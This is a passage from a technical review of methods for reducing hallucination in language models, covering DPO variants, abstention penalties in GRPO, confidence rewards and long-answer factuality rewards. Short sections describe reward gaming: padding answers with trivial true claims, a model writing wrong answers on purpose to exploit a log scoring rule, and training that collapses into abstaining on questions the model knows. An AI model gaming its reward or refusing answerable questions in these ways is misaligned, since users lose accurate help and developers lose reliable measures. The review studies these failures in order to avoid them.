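The two outcomes have the same loss because "2001" is a third more likely than "2002" in both. If each year had its own logit, DPO would raise the logit of "2001", lower that of "2002" by the same amount and leave that of "1999" unchanged, so the correct year would always become more likely. In a real model, each logit is the product of a shared hidden state and a vector specific to its token. Training moves the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "2001" and "2002". When those vectors are nearly the same, their difference can point towards some other token. The last column assumes that the logit of "1999" rises three times as much as that of "2001".

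In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement and produce it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless, as when Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and probability moved from "Yes" largely to other spellings of the same word. With longer answers, however, training on pairs meant to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers also lose probability on test prompts.

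Razin and colleagues' theory predicts more displacement when the two answers have similar hidden states. This matters for hallucination because an obvious way to make a clean pair is to copy a true answer and change a date. In the refusal experiment, removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding cross-entropy on the chosen answers.

### From factuality tuning to F-DPO

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had Llama models write several biographies of each person and ranked them by FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. DPO on these rankings raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies from 70.1% to 89.5%, and the number of correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1. Ranking by the model's own confidence, with no reference text, gave 84.6%. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found that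 Llama 2 70B made fewer false claims when trained on factuality pairs alone than after ordinary DPO, but on general instructions an automatic judge preferred its answers only 40.8% of the time. Adding ordinary preference pairs and changing the supervised fine-tuning removed that disadvantage and still raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3% to 47.9%. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that most preference losses improved factuality on the kind of question used in training, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds.

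Ordinary preference data can favour false answers, since a judge may prefer a confident paragraph about Sydney to the one-word answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method called F-DPO. It gives each answer a label h, which is 1 if the answer is hallucinated, and changes DPO in two ways.

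First, it swaps the two answers in any pair whose chosen answer is hallucinated and whose rejected answer is not. Afterwards the difference Δh = h_l − h_w is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if the labels agree. Second, it subtracts a margin from m:

L = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

Pairs with equal labels get ordinary DPO. For the others, the model has to favour the sound answer by a further λ before the loss becomes small. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend λ = 100, a very large value on this scale. If β is 0.1, the gradient factor that fades in ordinary DPO starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5, and it drops to 0.5 only when the odds of the sound answer over the hallucinated one have improved by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Until then the loss is close to a straight line in m, and training on it amounts to lowering cross-entropy on the sound answer while raising it on the hallucinated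 one.

λ has almost no influence on that gradient. With β = 0.1, the factor starts at 0.88 for λ = 20 and 0.993 for λ = 50, so raising λ further changes little. This agrees with the paper's finding that results are stable between 50 and 100. F-DPO's λ is therefore a target gap and does not set a price for hallucination, and doubling it from 100 would hardly alter the training. The low learning rate and the 25,000 pairs that still get ordinary DPO may be what keeps the model from degenerating.

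#### Data and results

The training data come from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a language model wrote corrupted versions of correct ones, each with two or three subtle errors. After balancing, the set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 in which only the rejected answer was hallucinated, 15,000 in which neither was, and 10,000 in which both were. A correct answer and its corrupted version form the kind of near-identical pair that Razin and colleagues warn about. Chaduvula and colleagues report the gap between the two answers but not whether the correct one became more likely.

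GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models. The rates below are shares of responses that it scored under 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
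| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, and F-DPO beat it on all seven. F-DPO made Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than the original model, although the abstract claims a consistent improvement over both the original models and ordinary DPO. Random variation is unlikely to explain the larger differences. Over three runs on Llama-3.2-1B, the average hallucination rate was 0.413 (standard error 0.007) with ordinary DPO and 0.292 (standard error 0.004) with F-DPO.

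Swapping alone lowered Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 0.080 to 0.036, the margin alone lowered it to 0.032, and both together lowered it to 0.008. On Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did about as well as the full method. The formula may explain why the margin helps without swapping, even though the data still contain pairs that mark the hallucinated answer as better. In those pairs Δh is −1, so the margin reduces their gradient almost to zero and they have little effect on training.

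F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084, which is the paper's headline result and the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o-mini also scored helpfulness, using a different prompt, and rated 49% of the model's answers inadequate before F-DPO and 12% after. Some of the fall in hallucinations may therefore come from repairing incomplete or unusable answers. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, F-DPO raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 0.017 to 0.030, about ten more responses, and lowered its helpfulness score from 8.21 to 8.00. The other six models' helpfulness scores on AlpacaEval stayed level or rose.

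The judge also seems to mix factuality with other qualities. When labelling the training data, it was instructed to mark any vague, incomplete or unverifiable answer as hallucinated. In one of the paper's test examples, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to a role-play text that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the text promoted illegal acts, and 9 to a reply that declined. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but because it judged both the training data and the test answers, a model could improve its score by learning what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. TruthfulQA gives some independent support. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50.0%, while ordinary DPO lowered the figure to 47.2%. But the test compares the probabilities of given answers, which is close to what a preference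 loss trains.

### Masking sentences and dropping the pairs

A long answer usually mixes true and false sentences, and DPO raises or lowers the probability of all of them together. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove the sentences that would push the model the wrong way. They sample several answers from the model, and an annotator model called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes y_w and the one with the smallest becomes y_l. The loss is again −log σ(βm), but with

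m = Σ (correct sentences s in y_w) log [p_θ(s)/p_ref(s)] − Σ (false sentences s in y_l) log [p_θ(s)/p_ref(s)]

False sentences in the chosen answer and true ones in the rejected answer do not count, though they stay in the context for the sentences that follow.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Correct claims (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4% | 23.4% |
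| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask gives better results with both judges, but ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs. The gain over the original model is 28 points with ANAH-v2 and only 6 with FActScore. On biographies, a task absent from the training data, the share of correct claims rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, partly because the model wrote less. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2.

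Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a 2024 relative of DPO, doesn't need pairs. It uses single answers labelled good or bad, raising the probability of good ones and lowering that of bad ones relative to the reference model, with a separate weight for each kind. This suits hallucination labels well, because an answer is usable even if no answer to the same prompt has the opposite label, and the weight on bad answers acts as an explicit penalty weight. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also uses one yes-or-no judgement per response, but as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

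### When the pairs go stale

DPO was designed for answers sampled from the reference model, but developers often reuse public pairs generated by other models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the method's primary limitation. Even pairs from the model itself go out of date as the model changes, like any fixed training text.

Two experiments on factuality suggest that results depend heavily on where the answers come from. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama on pairs from another model, InternLM2-7B, 59.4% of its sentences were correct, against 77.5% when they used Llama's own samples. Improving the preferred answers can even reduce accuracy. When Lin and colleagues let Llama 2 7B consult retrieved documents while writing the preferred biographies, its FActScore after DPO was 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when the pairs came from its unaided samples. Gu and colleagues also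 tried adding a reference document for the preferred answers only, and the trained model scored 39.4%, lower than before training. Lin and colleagues argue that such answers contain facts the model does not know, so it learns to assert unfamiliar things. Kaplan and colleagues' work on fine-tuning with new facts suggests a related danger.

Studies of general answer quality give mixed results on whether a model should train on its own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that pairs sampled from the current model are not always effective, and concludes that the mismatch between older text and the current model's text is not the only factor and may not be the main one. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model gained more from a much larger model's better answers than from its own, whereas instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models did worse when trained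 on text from elsewhere. F-DPO reduced measured hallucination with pairs that its models had not written. For factuality, though, a developer has a specific reason to prefer the model's own answers, since they seldom assert facts it has never learned.

In online DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt at every training step, a judge scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites research in which repeated collection beat a fixed dataset. However, the judge has to run throughout training, which is much of what DPO was meant to avoid. As a compromise that takes less computation, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) generates one batch from the current model before training starts and suggests mixing it with older pairs. The batch comes from the model being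 trained, but it still becomes outdated as the model changes.

Freshly sampled pairs do not help with rare errors because, as with GRPO, most groups of answers contain no hallucination, so the label cannot be used to rank them. Stored pairs avoid this problem for as long as the model still makes the errors they contain. However, DPO reduced hallucination less than online reinforcement learning did in a comparison on long answers (covered in a later section).

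## How does a penalty for wrong answers teach a model to abstain?

A hallucination label is 0 for both a correct answer and an abstention, so training on it does not favor correct answers over abstentions. In reinforcement learning, a developer can give each outcome a different reward, typically +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty weight λ determines how likely an answer must be to be correct for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Trained models do not always follow this threshold.

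### The abstention threshold

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being correct. The average reward for giving it is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. At λ = 0 it is zero, so every guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for creating this incentive. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

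If the reward for abstaining is *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps λ at 1 and treats *a* as a setting to tune. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher average reward than refusing when the probability of being correct is above two thirds. It also rewards verified facts in the model's reasoning. *TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed reward of 0 treats all questions as equally difficult. Its abstention reward falls from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all succeed. But at λ = 1, the abstention reward and the average reward for answering are both 0 when half the attempts succeed. The threshold therefore stays at 0.5, and the change only widens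 the gap between the two rewards on either side of it.

A judge's mistakes move the threshold. If the judge rejects a share m of correct answers, the probability of earning +1 drops to p(1 − m), and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p exceeds λ/[(1 + λ)(1 − m)]. At λ = 1, a judge that rejects half of all correct answers raises the threshold to 1, so the model does best by never answering. At λ = 9, rejecting a tenth of correct answers has the same effect.

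### How GRPO applies the rewards

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which compares each response with the others in a group of G responses to the same prompt. Besides subtracting the group's mean reward, it divides by the standard deviation. A response with reward rᵢ thus gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep each update small, GRPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, in the intended direction. Developers usually add a KL penalty.

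Suppose a group contains one correct response, two wrong ones and one abstention. At λ = 1 the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The last column shows the advantages if the developer scores the abstention as a wrong answer.

| Response | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | Abstention scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
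| Wrong (each) | −0.65 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Abstains | −0.43 | 0.30 | 0.89 | −0.58 |

With only two reward levels, training suppresses the abstention as strongly as the errors. A third level makes the abstention more likely after an update whenever the group's mean reward is negative. The mean is negative when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ), which is also when the threshold rule favors abstaining. In this example, one attempt in three is correct, so the abstention becomes more likely if λ is above 0.5.

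The size of the update is less faithful to the rule. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, consider a group with k abstentions and G − k wrong answers. The mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G and the standard deviation is λ√(k(G − k))/G. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ:

A(abstains) = √((G − k)/k)

A(wrong) = −√(k/(G − k))

With three wrong answers and one abstention, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and the abstention gets 1.73, whether λ is 0.1 or 9. λ cancels out in any group with only two kinds of outcome, because the standard deviation is proportional to the difference between the two rewards. It affects the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

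Che and colleagues find that the size of the penalty λ has no effect in GRPO when a model answers so rarely that a group of eight responses contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. Training therefore makes answering more likely on average if p is above 0.5, as if λ were 1. Suppose a developer chooses λ = 4.5, so that the model should answer only when p is above 0.82. A model that is right 70% of the time would earn an average reward of −0.65 by answering, yet GRPO would train it to answer.

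At a small λ, the distortion can cause too much abstention. Yang and colleagues trained agents that write their own search queries, using λ = 0.1, which sets the threshold at only 0.09. Standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. They fixed this by subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In one run with this fix, removing the penalty (λ = 0) lowered the share of attempted answers that were correct from 48.4% to 42.3% on ordinary question sets.

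### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of the three-level reward on short answers, using GRPO with λ = 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages as evidence, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and Llama 3.3 70B compared the answers with references.

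The table shows hallucination rate and accuracy as percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets. RFT fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, plus reasoning that ends in "I don't know" for questions it cannot answer. R-Tuning trains directly on "I don't know" for those questions. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. RLKF is an earlier method for training models to refuse unknown questions. The binary reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

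| Method | Qwen, no retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Qwen, retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 61.4 / 22.7 | 53.1 / 32.1 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 54.1 / 37.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.7 / 21.3 | 75.2 / 24.8 | 59.1 / 40.9 | 58.9 / 41.1 |
| RFT | 48.4 / 23.8 | 56.8 / 31.7 | 30.2 / 41.1 | 53.5 / 37.7 |
| R-Tuning | 11.3 / 9.8 | 33.5 / 19.9 | 35.6 / 37.7 | 48.8 / 40.1 |
| RLHF | 62.5 / 21.8 | 57.8 / 20.7 | 45.6 / 41.8 | 49.6 / 42.9 |
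| RLKF | 39.1 / 16.5 | 34.7 / 24.9 | 18.7 / 31.3 | 35.4 / 37.0 |
| Binary reward | 70.6 / 28.6 | 63.3 / 36.7 | 50.1 / 47.9 | 47.7 / 52.2 |
| TruthRL | 12.9 / 18.6 | 20.5 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 37.6 | 18.8 / 44.4 |

Wei and colleagues rank methods by truthfulness, which they define as accuracy minus hallucination rate, and TruthRL has the highest average in every column. On Qwen without retrieval, TruthRL lowered hallucination by 48.5 percentage points and accuracy by 4.1. Abstention therefore rose from about 16% to 69% of questions, and Qwen lost roughly one correct answer for every twelve errors it avoided. Of the answers Qwen still gave, 59% were correct, up from 27%. Llama with retrieval hallucinated less and became more accurate.

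However, comparing TruthRL with the untrained model understates how much accuracy is lost by using it. TruthRL's accuracy is 6 to 10 points lower than the same models reach when trained with the binary reward. A developer who wants as many correct answers as possible would choose the binary reward, but the hallucination rate would be 2.5 to 5.5 times as high.

The benefit was smaller on a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where average hallucination fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and accuracy hardly changed. On CRAG, two other judge models gave nearly the same hallucination rates for the trained Llama 3.1 8B as the original judge, so the result does not depend on one judge.

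#### Variants that gained nothing

Wei and colleagues labelled a training question as unanswerable for the model if none of 256 responses sampled before training was correct. They then gave +1 for abstaining on these questions and −1 for any other response. Average truthfulness fell from 25.6 to 23.2, and hallucination stayed at about 19%. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned. Three ways of adding a reward for good reasoning also failed to improve truthfulness on CRAG.

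Changing the abstention reward produced the expected trade-off on CRAG. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula above.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Hallucination | Abstention | Accuracy | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward is best, but their truthfulness score also gives abstentions 0 points, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If the score gave half a point per abstention, the model in the last row would score highest, by 51.6 to 49.2. The choice of reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, and this experiment can't show which reward is best.

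The choice of judge mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, hallucination on CRAG dropped to 3.6% and truthfulness to −3.6, so the model answered essentially no questions correctly. This probably happened because the check rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. For example, one CRAG reference answer is that the singer Lizzo "has never won" a certain award, so the correct answer "0" fails a literal comparison. As calculated above, at λ = 1 abstaining is the best policy when the judge rejects half of the correct answers.

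Training on fresh answers also helped. With retrieval, Llama's average hallucination rate was 51.1% after DPO on a fixed set of pairs, compared with 18.8% after TruthRL. Repeating DPO with new pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

### When abstention takes over

Che and colleagues argue that a penalty can silence a model even on questions it answers well. They consider a model that first decides whether to answer, with probability σ(v), where v is a logit and σ is the logistic function. For a question with probability p of a correct answer, the gradient on v of the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty is

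σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [p(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the value before training. The KL term should pull the model back if it abstains too much. But the factor in front multiplies both terms, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. At an answer probability of 0.001, the pull toward the original behaviour has only a thousandth of its nominal strength.

If each question had its own v, training would still end close to the correct rule. In a real model the questions share weights, so the penalties on hard questions also lower v on easy ones. Che and colleagues therefore predict a collapse when answering every question would lose points on average.

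They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions that met the condition. The model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover.

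TruthRL showed no such collapse with a suitable judge. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not have met the condition, since retrieval makes more of them answerable. This explanation is plausible for Llama with retrieval, whose truthfulness on CRAG was positive before training. It is less convincing for Qwen without retrieval, which started at −17.4 on CRAG and still answered about a third of the questions after training, mostly correctly. The set-ups also differ, because the model in TruthRL reasons before it abstains, whereas Che and colleagues forced the decision at the first token and did not test free-form refusals. Collapse occurred in their set-up, but how often it occurs in ordinary training is unknown.

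### Supervised training to say "I don't know"

A developer can teach abstention without a reward by fine-tuning on examples of it. In their implementation of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target answer for any question that the model got wrong in all 256 samples. On Qwen without retrieval, this lowered hallucination slightly more than TruthRL did, but accuracy fell to 9.8%, about half of TruthRL's.

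The R-Tuning model also began abstaining on questions of a different kind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91.3% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly. One reason may be that cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of the same short abstention, whereas GRPO lowers it in many groups that contain a correct answer. Wei and colleagues observed that, during training, the abstention rate fell in groups with a correct answer and rose in groups with only errors and abstentions.

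In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) wrote questions that pair a real term with an invented one, and target answers that explain the real term and admit that the invented one is unknown. This avoids testing what each model knows. They then replaced 12.9% of an ordinary fine-tuning set with these examples. For each of four models, they compared 100 training configurations with and without the replacement, 800 runs in all.

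The median score on a test with other invented terms rose by about 25 points for two versions of Gemma 3 4B, but by only 0.2 and 1.2 points for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. FActScore rose by only 0.4 to 0.9 points and the MMLU score fell by about 0.3, so learning to reject invented terms evidently does little to stop a model from misstating facts about real ones. Explicit refusals on real terms increased by up to 1.8 points, although the models also ignored those terms less often.

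### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state a confidence q, which the system uses to decide whether to show the answer. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring such statements under which the model does best on average by stating its true probability of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

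R = c − (q − c)²

If the model states confidence q in an answer that is correct with probability p, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q = p, where the reward is p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to the penalty λ. Suppose a system shows an answer only if q exceeds a threshold t, and receives a reward of 1 − t if the answer is correct and −t if it is wrong. Dividing these values by 1 − t gives the earlier reward with λ = t/(1 − t). Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the system's reward is q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. Their method therefore trains for all thresholds at once, so a developer can choose one afterwards without retraining.

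The logarithmic score is also proper, but it does not work here because a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. The score adds log q to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An honest model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.20 for correctness and −0.50 from the score, a total of −0.30. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, it would earn 0. An honest attempt earns more only when the chance of being right is above about 0.65. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allow such gaming but did not show concrete evidence of it on practical datasets.

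Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
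|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. But the model still answered every question, and 38% of its answers were wrong. Withholding low-confidence answers would help, but the stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.69, so many errors would remain or many correct answers would be withheld. Ranking answers by the average probability of their tokens gave a slightly higher AUC, 0.72. The main improvement is therefore that the stated confidence matches the accuracy, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

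Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward because a model that must always answer cannot collapse into constant abstention during training. They give correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the average reward is p² when q = p. This curve is nearly flat near p = 0, so a model that seldom answers correctly gains little reward by improving slightly. In their experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's hidden state with a linear probe and did not test confidence stated in words.

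A developer could also state the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this in training, drawing a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each example and setting the penalty to match. The trained model's refusal and hallucination rates barely changed with the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method meant to fix this, so that one model can adapt to different users' tolerance for error.

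### Does abstention track what the model knows?

A model could learn to abstain on questions that look difficult, such as those with obscure names, without assessing its own knowledge. Questions that look difficult are often ones the model can't answer, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't show whether it has learned to assess what it knows.

Some TruthRL results suggest that the trained model abstains selectively. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time, against 24.0% on the full set. Its behaviour on GSM8K also shows that it did not abstain on every unfamiliar kind of question. But it may be responding to how questions look, since difficult questions may share visible features and arithmetic problems look nothing like the factual questions on which it learned to abstain.

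Ren and colleagues repeated TruthRL's training on two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, as a rival to their own method, with less encouraging results. Their percentages imply these counts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on samples of 300 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| SimpleQA, after | 4 | 183 | 113 |
| Chinese SimpleQA, before | 18 | 205 | 77 |
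| Chinese SimpleQA, after | 11 | 180 | 109 |

On the Chinese questions, correct answers fell by 39% and wrong ones by only 12%, so the model did worse than if it had withheld answers at random. The pattern was weaker in the second model, Skywork-OR1-7B. The counts of correct answers are small, but the wrong answers also show that the model abstained too rarely. A model that is right on about 2% of its SimpleQA attempts should abstain on nearly all of the questions at λ = 1, yet it still answered more than 60% of them.

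A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only the available evidence. Yang and colleagues compared how often agents abstained when the collection they searched included passages stating the answer and when all those passages had been deleted. In their first tests, models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing. After training with their own method, which also rewards abstention when the evidence is missing, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions without the evidence and 27.8% with it, and Llama 3.1 8B on 52.5% and 25.0%. Agents often fail to find evidence that is present, so some abstentions are justified even when the evidence hasn't been deleted. But the trained Qwen agent still answered most of the questions when the evidence was missing.

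## How can long answers be penalised without rewarding empty ones?

A short answer is right, wrong or an abstention, so one label describes it. A biography may contain thirty claims, nine of them true, and a developer has to decide how to reward that mixture. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a model can raise it by adding trivial facts. If the reward requires the whole answer to be free of errors, padding doesn't help, but the safest answer has almost no content.

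### The share of false claims

Most programs that check long answers work in three steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that make sense on their own. A search program then looks for evidence on each claim, and a second model judges whether the evidence supports it. FActScore searches Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later method, searches Google and extracts only verifiable claims. If F of the T claims are supported, the answer's precision is F/T and its hallucination rate per claim is 1 − F/T.

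An answer with ten claims, three of them false, has a hallucination rate of 30%. If the model adds twenty trivial truths, the rate drops to 3 in 30, or 10%, although all three errors remain. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this dilution in *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical language model. A model can also lower its rate by leaving claims out, since an answer with only one certain fact has a rate of 0%.

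Both loopholes follow from how precision is calculated. If F of an answer's T claims are true, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected precision from F/T to (F + p)/(T + 1), which is an improvement whenever p is greater than F/T. In an answer that is 70% true, an informative claim with a 65% chance of being true therefore lowers the expected score, while a platitude that is almost certainly true raises it. As the model drops its weaker claims, the answer's precision rises, and so does the probability above which a claim improves the score, until only the surest claims remain.

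A developer could instead give +1 for each true claim and −λ for each false one. The threshold then stays at λ/(1 + λ), as it does for short answers, and the model loses reward by leaving out a claim that is probably true. But every platitude earns a full point, so the model gains by writing as many as it can. Neither formula accounts for whether a claim is worth including.

### The all-or-nothing label

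An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer contains no false claims and 0 otherwise. An answer with 29 true claims and one wrong date scores 0, the same as one that is entirely invented. If an answer has 30 claims and each is independently 95% likely to be true, it has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of scoring 1. If each claim is only 70% likely to be true, about one answer in 44,000 scores 1. Nearly every group of samples in GRPO would then receive only zeros, and the model would learn nothing from them.

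Under this reward, each extra claim multiplies the chance of passing by at most 1, so neither padding nor a useful claim can raise the expected reward. If each claim multiplies that chance by 0.95, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time, while an empty answer always passes. Something else in the objective has to make the model write informative answers.

### A reward for relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early model that found a way to pad its answers. To the question of who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their remedy is a reward with three parts:

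R = F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · J

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to discourage irrelevant content. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate responses, then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

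| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

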